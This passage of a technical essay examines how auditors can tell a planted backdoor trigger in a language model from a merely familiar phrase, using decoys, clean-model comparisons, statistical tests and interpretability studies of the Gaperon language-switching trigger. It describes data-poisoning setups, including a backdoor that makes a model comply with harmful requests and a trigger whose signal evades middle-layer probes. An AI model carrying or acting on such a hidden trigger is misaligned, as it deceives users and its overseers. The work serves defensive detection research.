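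Filtering can change the frequency of some kinds of text much more. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with several quality filters. The DCLM filter put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common. The same could happen to a motto that appears mainly on educational pages. Testers can therefore use public counts to separate rare phrases from common ones, but not to match a control closely to a trigger in frequency.

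Searches of public text can't show what someone planted in private data. If a model completes a phrase that is absent from public text, it probably learned the phrase elsewhere, perhaps from poisoned documents or licensed books. The tester should search only text from before the model's training cutoff, because later pages may discuss a published trigger. If the training data is closed, it makes more sense to match control phrases by how reliably the model completes them than by estimated counts.

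### A decoy as frequent as the trigger

Poisoning itself makes a trigger frequent. Gaperon's 25,600 insertions may well outnumber the occurrences of many famous Latin phrases, although nobody seems to have published the comparison. A tester could check this for *carpe diem* with a few searches. A decoy, which is an invented phrase planted as often as the trigger but without a payload, is a stricter control than any motto.

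Khilar did this on a small scale, using the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and five decoys: "Nadir protocol:", "Zenith phase:", "Zenith complete:", "Safety protocol:" and "Note:". Each of the six phrases appeared on 12.5% of the training prompts, and the remaining 25% had no prefix. The model learned to agree with wrong answers after the trigger and to answer correctly after the decoys. Khilar used this setup to test a method that finds triggers from a model's weights, since a method that only detected frequent prefixes would also pick out the decoys.

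Khilar's pilot models, in which the trigger was the most frequent prefix, suggest why equal frequency matters. When Khilar compared models that had learned only correct answers, the method still ranked a piece of the trigger as high as fourth out of 49,152 tokens. Those models had no backdoor, so the phrase's frequency probably made it stand out.

No published study seems to have tested a decoy matched in this way in a language-switching model. Several come close:

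| Study | Backdoor | Planted text with no payload | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Agreement with wrong answers | Five decoys, each as frequent as the trigger | A change of language |
| Godey and colleagues | Switches to French and German | 130 entries of invented facts | Decoys that resemble the triggers |
| *Apertus* | Switch to German | Book passages, planted 1 to 128 times | A reliable trigger |
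| Wei and colleagues | None | Varied texts, planted up to 256 times | A trigger |

Gaperon's German trigger is a partial control for familiarity. It occurs exactly as often as the French trigger, so familiarity alone can't explain why the two lead to different languages. But the German trigger has its own payload, which would hide any weaker effect of familiarity.

The previous section proposed planting two invented phrases, with French after one and the original English after the other. The second phrase is not quite neutral, because training teaches the model to continue in English after it. To fix this, the tester would plant a third phrase in English text but exclude the words after it from the training loss, so that the model would learn the phrase without learning what should follow it.

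| Planted phrase | Text after it | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | French translation | The phrase and a link to French |
| English decoy | Original English | The phrase and a link to English |
| Unlinked decoy | Original English, excluded from the penalty | Only the phrase |

If familiarity by itself causes switching, the unlinked decoy should produce more French than an invented phrase that the model has never seen. If only the planted link matters, both should produce the same amount of French.

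Before training, the tester should confirm that the phrases are absent from the corpus and that the model can't complete them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran a similar check with invented documents. Their models completed almost none of the documents before training and almost none of the held-out ones afterwards, so any success on the training documents came from the training. After training, the tester should run the completion test on all three phrases, because phrases that appear equally often may not be equally familiar.

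Planting the phrases together could also change the backdoor. Training on an English decoy that resembles the trigger may teach the model to tell them apart, making the trigger more exact. Wei and colleagues checked for interference between their planted texts by training three extra models, each with only one type of text. A tester could likewise train one model with only the trigger and another with only the unlinked decoy.

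Testers can't add a decoy to a finished model's original training, but they can use Gaperon's invented facts as a makeshift one. The model saw these facts during pretraining, and they have no payload. A tester could take distinctive names from them, keep those that the model completes as reliably as the trigger, and check whether any of them makes the model write in French.

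## Does the phrase have the same effect in a model without the backdoor?

To find out how a suspect model would have responded to the suspected phrase if nobody had planted a backdoor, a tester needs a clean model, meaning a comparable model trained without the backdoor. Control phrases and decoys only show how the suspect model responds to other phrases.

### Four conditions

The tester runs the same prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, each with and without the phrase. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used this design on 18 open models. The trigger was "please answer precisely", an ordinary request that might affect any model's answers, and the backdoor made answers subtly wrong. The clean models answered 89.6% of factual questions correctly without the phrase. Adding the phrase to a clean model's prompts, or leaving it out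 of a backdoored model's, changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The backdoored models' accuracy fell to 14.8% when the prompts included the phrase.

Let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the rates of the payload in the backdoored model with and without the phrase, and let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the same rates in the clean model. The effect of the backdoor is

$$E = (b_1 - b_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

The second bracket is what the phrase does anyway. If a motto makes both models switch to French equally often, $E$ is zero.

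Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, applied the design to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The payload was compliance with harmful requests. To check that their result didn't depend on one trigger, they repeated the experiment with the phrase "drifting foundry sway" and 115 requests:

| Model | Complied without the phrase | Complied with the phrase | Change |
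|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.6% | 7.8% | +5.2 points |
| Backdoored | 0.0% | 67.0% | +67.0 points |

The effect of the backdoor is therefore 67.0 − 5.2 = 61.8 points. Looking only at the backdoored model gives 67.0, which includes the phrase's effect in a clean model. Comparing the two models only with the phrase gives 59.2, which doesn't account for the backdoored model's lower compliance without the phrase. The three figures are close because the backdoor is strong, but with a weak one, the choice of comparison could change the conclusion about whether the phrase is a trigger.

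The clean model matters more when the payload is already common. In another experiment, a clean, older DeepSeek chat model complied with 27.3% of harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. The backdoored version complied with 23.9% without the trigger and 79.5% with it, an effect of 55.6 percentage points. Fogel and colleagues also report 82.8% compliance on the 58 of 88 requests that the model refused in all three other conditions. That filter isolates compliance caused by the backdoor, but it would be a poor choice for testing a familiar phrase because it discards every request on which the phrase worked in the clean model, and those requests are the evidence that the phrase has an ordinary effect.

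Subtraction can also understate a backdoor. Suppose a motto makes a clean model switch to French on 60% of passages, and the same motto, planted as a trigger, makes a backdoored model switch on 98%. If neither model switches without the motto, $E$ is only 38 points, even though the backdoor alone might have produced the 98% rate. A tester should therefore report all four rates as well as $E$.

### Can chance imitate a weak trigger?

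The clean model gave harmful answers to 3 of 115 requests (2.6%) without the phrase "drifting foundry sway" and 9 of 115 (7.8%) with it. The phrase apparently tripled the rate in a model that had no backdoor, so a tester who saw only those two numbers might report a weak trigger.

McNemar's test is suitable here because each request appears twice, once with the phrase and once without. It ignores the requests that gave the same result both times. Let $g$ be the number of requests that gain the payload when the tester adds the phrase, and $l$ the number that lose it. If the phrase made no overall difference, each changed request would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When $g$ and $l$ differ, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

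$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(g,\,l)} \binom{g+l}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{g+l}$$

The percentages show only that $g - l = 6$, which leaves four possibilities:

| Gained the payload | Lost the payload | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 |

The mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend it because the exact test is too cautious. In 9,595 simulated settings with no real difference, a test at the 5% level gave a false positive at most 3.7% of the time with the exact version and 4.95% with the mid-p version. One of their medical examples has the same 7-to-1 split as the second row, among 21 children instead of 115 requests, and gives the same p-values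 because they depend only on the cases that changed.

So the tripling could be anything from weak to fairly good evidence of an effect, depending on counts that can't be determined from the percentages. The measurement is also somewhat noisy. When Fogel and colleagues tested their main trigger on the same set of requests, the clean model without a phrase complied with 1.7% of them, or two requests instead of three. The software always picked the most probable next token, so the two runs should have matched.

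Even a very low p-value would show only that the phrase has some effect in the clean model. Perhaps any three odd words make the model slightly less likely to refuse. The tester can check by trying other three-word phrases in the same model.

Using a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated would be a mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compared several prompts on the same documents, describes such a test as invalid and less powerful for this design.

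### How many prompts does a small effect need?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of paired prompts. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$, it is

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the change across prompts. If a share $u$ of prompts gains the payload and a share $v$ loses it, then $\delta = u - v$ and $\sigma^2 = u + v - \delta^2$. The experiment had 115 requests, but a tester would need between about 143 and 293 to reliably detect a rise from 2.6% to 7.8%, depending on which row of the table above is right.

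The next table shows the formula's results for a language-switching test, assuming that 1% of passages switch to French only when the phrase is absent. The last column uses a stricter threshold for a tester who tries 40 phrases.

| Rise in switching | Passages for one phrase | Passages for each of 40 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 87 | 183 |
| 5 points | 212 | 447 |
| 2 points | 778 | 1,639 |
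| 1 point | 2,347 | 4,950 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes more than twice as many passages. A test with 200 passages is more than enough for a trigger like Gaperon's, but it would usually miss a rise of two points.

Pairing, which means running the same prompts on both models, greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. In 40 comparisons between models on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that a common formula for unpaired data required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. Multiplying an unpaired sample size by one minus the correlation can give the wrong paired sample size. For three of the five calculation methods that Kotawala examined, this shortcut gives half the right number. In one example, it gives 515 prompts when the test needs 1,028.

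The formula covers one model with and without the phrase. To test $E$, the tester subtracts the clean model's change from the backdoored model's change on each prompt and averages the differences, then repeatedly resamples the prompts to get a margin of error. By a rough calculation, the margin for "drifting foundry sway" is about ten points either side of 61.8. If the changes in the two models are equally variable and unrelated, measuring $E$ takes about twice as many prompts as measuring the change in one model.

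The tester should also fix the number of prompts in advance. Someone who keeps adding prompts until the result looks significant will eventually find an effect that isn't there. Some methods allow continuous checking, but Kotawala found that they roughly doubled the number of questions needed on a 12,032-question benchmark.

### Correcting for many phrases

A tester who tries 40 harmless phrases at the 5% level should expect up to two false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of phrases. Two other corrections sort the p-values from lowest to highest and give each its own limit. Suppose five phrases have these p-values:

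| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags one phrase. Holm flags phrases down the list until a p-value exceeds its limit, which gives three. Benjamini–Hochberg flags every phrase up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit, which gives four.

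Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm, and Holm is never worse than Bonferroni at finding real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged phrases. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) uses it across 408 comparisons. Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible way to choose which phrases to test again on new prompts. A tester should use Holm before accusing a supplier of planting a trigger.

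The correction should count every phrase the tester tried, including those left out of the report. Fogel and colleagues chose "drifting foundry sway" from a pool of 24 phrases before training and without looking at its effect, so that choice needs no correction. If they had tried all 24 on the clean model and reported the largest rise, the Bonferroni limit would have been about 0.002. None of the possible p-values for the rise from 3 requests to 9 would have been that low.

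A strong trigger needs few extra prompts to pass these corrections. With one phrase, the exact test needs at least six prompts that gain the payload and none that lose it. Hughes and colleagues scanned about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, and 20 such prompts would be enough even after a Bonferroni correction for that many tokens. But a correction removes only false alarms due to chance. If a phrase has a real effect for ordinary reasons, testing more prompts will lower its p-value, and the tester will still need a clean model to explain the effect.

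### When there is no clean twin

The ideal clean model is trained in the same way as the suspect model and on the same data, except for the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in *ToxScreen*, but they argue that a real auditor can't count on having a trusted reference model. That is fair when a supplier trained the suspect model from scratch. Many models are fine-tuned from a public one, though, and the auditor can start by comparing the suspect model with that one.

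**The base model** is the model before fine-tuning. It is a good comparison if someone planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, but not if they planted it during pretraining, because the base model would then contain it too. Suppose a company fine-tunes Gaperon-8B and an auditor uses the original Gaperon-8B as the clean model. The French trigger would probably work in both, so $E$ would be near zero and the auditor would dismiss a real trigger as an ordinary phrase.

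Comparing a suspect model with its base model can also cause false alarms, because harmless fine-tuning changes how a model responds to many phrases. Khilar scored every token in a small model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning acted on it. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so much of what looks distinctive about a fine-tuned model is common to fine-tunes of that base. Khilar therefore compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes and recommends at least five, plus a separate reference model.

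The training of these clean models should match the suspect's as closely as possible. When the training recipes differed, an unadjusted version of Khilar's method flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Khilar's results concern weights rather than output, but a phrase's effect on the output could plausibly depend on the recipe too.

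**An earlier checkpoint** is a copy of the suspect model that the developer saved during training, so it has the same tokenizer and architecture. Souly and colleagues measured language switching during pretraining, so a tester can run the same kind of test on checkpoints that haven't yet been trained as assistants.

It is hard to choose a checkpoint that is early enough to be clean but late enough to be comparable. If Gaperon's developers spread their 25,600 poisoned samples evenly through training, the first 1% already contained 256 of them, about as many as it took to plant a gibberish backdoor in other models. A checkpoint that early may also write poor French and have memorised few mottoes, so an ordinary link between a motto and French could appear later in training and look planted. A tester with enough computing power could reduce this problem by training the early checkpoint further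 on data known to be clean.

**A model trained on similar data** is often the only comparison available when the supplier releases just the final weights. It might have a different tokenizer, less French in its training data or fewer copies of a particular passage, and any of these could remove an ordinary effect. The model being tested would then look backdoored because the comparison model had never learned the text that usually surrounds the motto. The opposite mistake is possible if an attacker put poisoned pages on the public web and both developers collected them. Both models could then respond to the trigger in the same way, making the backdoor look like an ordinary effect.

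Clean models also differ from one another. In the 18-model study by Fogel and colleagues, the average change in accuracy across the harmless conditions was 0.2 points for the Aya Expanse model and 6.0 points for GPT-OSS. Some of that difference must be noise, but it shows that relying on one comparison model is risky.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) instead scores a suspect model by its median distance from a pool of clean models, and sets the threshold that best separates known clean models from known poisoned ones. For a phrase, the tester could measure the change in switching in each clean model and check whether the suspect's change falls outside their range. With five clean models, a harmless suspect would show the largest change about one time in six, so the size of the gap matters. If switching rose by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 points in the clean models,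 a rise of 97 points in the suspect would be very hard to dismiss, but a rise of 4 could be chance.

### The dispute over comparing clean and poisoned models

Lasnier and colleagues object to comparing clean models with poisoned ones at all. They cite a 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer, who compared the attention patterns of clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found differences in the later layers. Some of those differences may be part of the trigger's mechanism and others side effects of training on poisoned data, but the comparison can't separate them. Lasnier and colleagues instead compare the real trigger with fake ones inside a single poisoned model.

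A blog post by Hughes and colleagues provides good evidence of such side effects. They compared backdoored models with clean fine-tunes on four standard tests. Accuracy hardly changed on three of them, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary methods. A tester who compared only a clean and a poisoned model could mistake either change for the effect of a trigger.

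The four-condition design removes part of this problem. A side effect that is equally strong with and without the phrase appears in both $b_1$ and $b_0$ and cancels out. Side effects that need a phrase, but that other phrases can also cause, remain. For example, the Qwen2.5-3B model that Sumit and colleagues poisoned with "tq" refused almost every request ending in any odd pair of letters. In a comparison with a clean model, "zx" would probably have scored nearly as high as "tq". The tester should therefore run the control phrases through both models.

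Fake triggers can't replace the clean model, because they don't show what the phrase did before the poisoning. Suppose a suspect model switches to French on 90% of passages after a Latin motto and on 1% after invented Latin. Either an attacker or a source like the bilingual magazine could have caused that difference. If an otherwise identical clean model switches on 88% of passages after the motto, ordinary training explains nearly all of the effect. If it switches on only 1%, the effect must come from data used to train only the suspect model.

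Lasnier and colleagues lose little by not using a clean model, because they already know that Gaperon's triggers were planted. When a tester doesn't know whether a phrase is a trigger, a clean model is more important for more familiar phrases.

The two approaches can also be combined to study a model's internals. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to other tokens when processing each one, in clean and backdoored versions of BERT. The backdoored models concentrated their attention on the trigger, which the clean models seldom did. On inputs without the trigger, the backdoored models' attention looked normal. A general side effect of poisoning should have appeared on those inputs too, so the concentration is probably specific to the trigger. Its strength varied widely between parts of the model.

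## Can a model's internals tell a trigger from a familiar phrase?

On the evidence so far, a model's internals only partly distinguish a trigger from a familiar phrase. Researchers have traced how Gaperon's French trigger changes the output, from the layers that recognise the phrase to the layer that produces French words. But a model also has to recognise a motto or an idiom before completing it, and it seems to do so in much the same way. Three studies have examined Gaperon's internals, and none describes a test with famous phrases, even in its appendices.

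Gaperon-8B processes text in 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For each token, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Each layer has 32 *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the numbers for the final token of the prompt.

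### Activation patching

Activation patching shows which parts of a model carry a trigger's effect. It takes three runs:

1. Give the model an English passage followed by the trigger, and save its internal states.
2. Run the same passage with something else in the trigger's place, so that the model favours English.
3. Repeat run 2, but swap one internal state for the one saved from run 1.

If run 3 favours French more than run 2 did, the swapped state carried something that leads to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* measures this with $LD$, the logit difference between French and English tokens:

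$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{replaced}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{replaced}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose the difference is 5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 with the replacement, a gap of 7.9. If swapping one state from run 1 into run 2 raises the second figure to 1.55, the swap recovers 3.95 of that gap, or 50%. Swapping from run 2 into run 1 tests whether the trigger needs that state to work.

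The method can only find differences between the two inputs, so the choice of replacement matters. If random English words replace the trigger, the inputs differ in several ways at once, because only the original has a phrase that is linked to French, familiar to the model and Latin in appearance. A swap that restores French doesn't show which of these properties the state carried.

### Trigger heads and language heads

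Lasnier and colleagues replaced the trigger with their ten invented Latin phrases, which removes differences in length and general appearance. They then patched one attention head at a time, swapping in its average state across all the prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first token of a French or German continuation became. They used an average so that the result wouldn't depend on the subject of one passage. They called the ten heads with the largest effects the trigger heads.

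They found the heads for ordinary language choice in the same way, but without a trigger. They gave the model a passage in French and the same passage in English, and measured the probability of a French continuation after each. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish.

To compare two sets of ten heads, they used the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets share $x$ heads, the index is

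$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

Across the three model sizes, the sets of trigger heads and language heads shared three to six heads out of ten (an index of 0.18 to 0.43). In the 8B model, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, and the chance of sharing five or more is below one in a million. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over parts of the model that already control the output language. Italian and Spanish have no triggers in Gaperon but use many of the same heads, so poisoning probably didn't create those heads.

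The shared heads don't necessarily do the same thing in both cases. For the most strongly shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. For French in the 8B model it was 0.37, a fairly modest match.

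This overlap makes it harder to tell a trigger from an ordinary phrase. A motto that often comes before French text would probably also act through the language heads. An auditor who found those heads active after a phrase would learn that the model was about to write French, but not whether a backdoor or an ordinary association was the cause.

Lasnier and colleagues also patched the residual stream at every trigger token in every layer. The information that leads to the switch gathers at the trigger's last token, usually between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. In the 8B model, this happens within the first four layers.

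Early recognition of a phrase doesn't reliably show that it was planted either, because the real trigger is also more familiar to the model than the invented phrases. Some of the early states could just mark the phrase as a known string, and later layers could then use that mark to look up what follows.

### Three stages from Latin to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* follows the French trigger through Gaperon-8B in more detail and divides its path into three stages.

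Composition happens mainly in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens in the state of the last one. Many heads contribute. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recover 20–25%.

**Propagation** covers the middle layers, up to layer 30. These layers add almost nothing to the French signal, but replacing the last token's state at any one of them almost eliminates the trigger's effect. The attention heads of layer 17 may add to the signal, with an average recovery of 22%, but that figure varied widely between prompts, and the researchers couldn't establish what the layer does.

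The last layer's MLP reads out the signal by turning it into high scores for French words. Patching this MLP alone recovers about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as patching any other single component.

Neither composition nor readout identifies a planted trigger. The model might use composition to recognise any familiar phrase. The study doesn't rule this out, because none of its replacements for the trigger was a familiar phrase. The researchers report that, at readout, the last layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike.

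### What linear probes miss

The middle stage is more distinctive, because there the signal doesn't look like French. The researchers showed this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. They ran 30 pairs of French and English sentences through the model and saved the residual stream at each layer. For each layer, they then fitted a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

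$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

was close to 1 when the state $x$ came from a French sentence and close to 0 when it came from an English one. Finally, they applied the probes to prompts containing the trigger.

The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. After the trigger, they put the probability of French near zero from layer 17 to layer 26, and it returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer. A defence that checks the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss this trigger, even though replacing the last token's state at any of those layers stops the switch to French.

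The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal to the one that normally separates French from English, but their own check supports this only weakly. They calculated the French–English direction from each pair of sentences, and these directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. The middle layers have no stable French–English direction to which the signal could be orthogonal.

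Each probe has 4,096 weights but was trained on only 60 sentences, so many different sets of weights would separate the two languages perfectly. A probe that finds one of them could miss other signs of French. The probes may also have learned to detect the language of the existing text instead of the language that comes next. A triggered prompt is English with three Latin-looking words at the end, so "English" would then be the correct answer. An English request for a French translation would be a good control, because the prompt is in English and the answer is in French.

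Probes might still help identify familiar phrases. If a motto leads to French because it usually appears in French text, a probe of the middle layers might detect French after the motto but English after a planted trigger. None of the Gaperon studies tested this, and a probe might also miss the link between a motto and French.

### Noise or neutral words?

Most of the study's patching experiments corrupt the trigger by replacing its tokens' embeddings, the numbers that first represent them in the model, with random Gaussian values. This method is standard, but it can do more than remove the trigger. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar gibberish instead of English.

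The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in the trigger's place. From layer 7 onwards, this method and the noise method agreed to within about three percentage points on how much French each swap restored. At layer 3, restoring the last token's state recovered 47% of the effect with common words but only 1% with noise.

The two baselines start from different logit differences, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with words, but this explains little of the gap. A patched value of 2, for example, would count as 45% recovery with noise and 56% with words. The researchers think the gap arises because noise at the other trigger positions disrupts the heads in layers 4 to 7, so they can't use the restored state, while neutral words leave those heads working normally.

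The methods disagree about the early layers, which matter most to a tester interested in familiarity because that is where a model recognises phrases. A tester who used only noise would conclude that the last token carries almost nothing useful at layer 3, whereas with neutral words about half of the effect seems to be there already. Neutral words are the better default, but solving the familiarity problem would require a replacement phrase that is as familiar to the model as the trigger.

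### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same numbers for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these purposes. It first converts the state $x$ into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero, and then rebuilds the state from the few that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is the direction that the feature adds to the state, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat{x}$ and penalises using many features. Ideally, each feature then represents something recognisable, such as French text or the end of a sentence.

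Antoun and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B, with up to 131,072 features each. To find features tied to a trigger, they compared three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that ended with the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into the target language
- 100,000 samples of Gaperon's training mix, with the triggers removed

The last two help to exclude features that respond to any task with French or German output, or to something common in ordinary text.

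They scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the feature's activations that occur on the trigger) with recall $R$ (the share of triggers on which it activates):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A feature that activates on every trigger and nowhere else scores 1. One feature in the last layer of the 8B model activated on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, so it scored 0.32.

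### Detectors and causal handles

A feature with a high F1 responds to the trigger but may not affect the output. Antoun and colleagues therefore call a feature a *detector* if it has a high F1, and a *causal handle* only if changing it changes the output language. A feature can qualify as a causal handle in either of two ways. In ablation, they set the feature to zero on triggered prompts and check whether the model stops switching languages. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the model's activations on prompts without a trigger and check whether the model starts writing in the target language. They consider a feature part of the trigger's mechanism only if it is both a detector and a causal handle.

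Ablation needs an extra check because an autoencoder's copy of a model's state is never perfect. If using the copy is enough to stop the switch, removing a feature from it can't show that the feature caused the switch. Antoun and colleagues therefore count an ablation only if the model still switches for at least half of the prompts when it uses the unaltered copy.

The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model from one type of autoencoder, trained on text with extra triggers added. Each row covers several autoencoders, so its figures may come from different ones.

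| Part of the layer | Best F1, either trigger | French after steering | Fall in French after ablation | Fall in German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

All three parts contain nearly perfect detectors, but only the residual stream provides useful control. In the best French case, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English. For German, ablation cut the share from 92% to zero, but steering with these autoencoders never produced any German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that Gaperon saw too little German in training, but steering at this layer did produce some German with autoencoders trained on other data.

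Indirect estimates of a feature's influence can be misleading. A gradient-based calculation, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature, ranked the feature with an F1 of 0.32 among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts. But when Antoun and colleagues ablated that feature together with two similar ones, the French rate rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.77. These features probably reflect a choice of French that the model has already made.

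Features can detect something without controlling the output, and this happens outside backdoors too. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features in the first half of Gemma 2 mostly reflect the input, while those in the last third mostly promote particular output words, and few do both. When they strongly boosted a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school" over and over. Boosting an output feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the general point that a feature's activity is not enough to show that it contributes to the output.

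### What a detector might be detecting

A feature that responds to the trigger could be doing so simply because the trigger is a memorised string. Good evidence suggests that such features exist for names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared athletes, films, cities and songs that Gemma 2 could answer questions about with ones it couldn't. One feature responded to known names of all four types, and another to unknown ones, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

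These features also affect the output. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer almost every question in their test, and it also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Changing a model's internal signal of familiarity can therefore change its behavior, although they tested refusals and not changes of language. Their comparison between real and made-up names also resembles the comparison between real and invented triggers, so a study comparing triggers this way could pick up familiarity by accident.

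Antoun and colleagues' best detectors are probably too specific to be features for familiar phrases in general. The detector in their strongest French run activated on all 5,000 triggers with a precision of 0.998, which means only about ten false activations in roughly 100 million tokens of ordinary text. That much text contains many mottoes, idioms and well-known names, and a general familiarity feature would have activated on them too, giving it a much lower precision.

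But the detectors could recognise these strings without encoding what should follow them. In all four residual-stream autoencoders in the table, a single feature detected both the French and the German trigger with an F1 above 0.99. One feature can score this highly on both because the comparison text for each trigger doesn't include the other. Such a feature can't by itself determine which language the model uses.

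Antoun and colleagues interpret shared features like this one as a reusable part for detecting triggers. They found such features in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8B model but in none of the 10 eligible layers of the 1B model. The features may instead mark strange Latin that the model saw thousands of times, a description that fits both triggers equally well.

The autoencoders' training data may also favour detectors. In the runs shown in the table, about 1% of the training examples contained triggers. An autoencoder would probably learn a feature for any phrase that common, whether or not it had a payload. When only about 0.02% of the examples contained triggers, the best F1 for the French trigger at layer 15 was 0.946, still high but no longer perfect. A fair comparison would add a famous phrase to the same share of training examples as the trigger.

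Ablation doesn't distinguish a trigger from a familiar phrase either. If a model has to recognise a phrase to produce the payload, disabling that recognition will stop the payload, just as it would stop a model from completing a motto. The fall from 0.82 to 0.03 shows that the trigger depends on those features, but it doesn't show that anyone planted them.

Successful steering doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because it can work through ordinary language features. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, they found one feature that switched the output to French on 91% of untriggered prompts and another that switched it to German on 93%. An auditor could find features like these in a bilingual model with no backdoor.

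Some evidence suggests that backdoors have more in common inside a model than the familiarity of their triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a trigger of three unusual words and about the same number of poisoned examples. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. Removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing backdoors that changed the output to capitals or lower case. Removing one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. The triggers were about equally frequent, so frequency alone can't explain why only some removals suppressed the French backdoor.

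### How models recall idioms

The early stages of the trigger's path closely resemble the way models process idioms. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) used a more detailed form of patching to study eight English idioms in Gemma 2-2B. One replacement for "a piece of cake" was "a slice of cake", which has a similar literal meaning but doesn't mean "easy". Attention heads connected the idiom's words mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged by layers 3 to 5 of 26. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last token. Gaperon also combines its trigger's tokens at the last one, at a similar depth.

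Several attention heads took part in processing more than one idiom, but Gomes found no general signal for "this is an idiom". In one of these heads, a score for how strongly one word attends to another was 72 for "bucket" and "kicked", but 14 for "sack" and "kicked". Each idiom seems to depend on its own match between words, even when it shares heads with other idioms. If triggers work the same way, an auditor can't expect to find one internal signal that all familiar phrases have and triggers lack.

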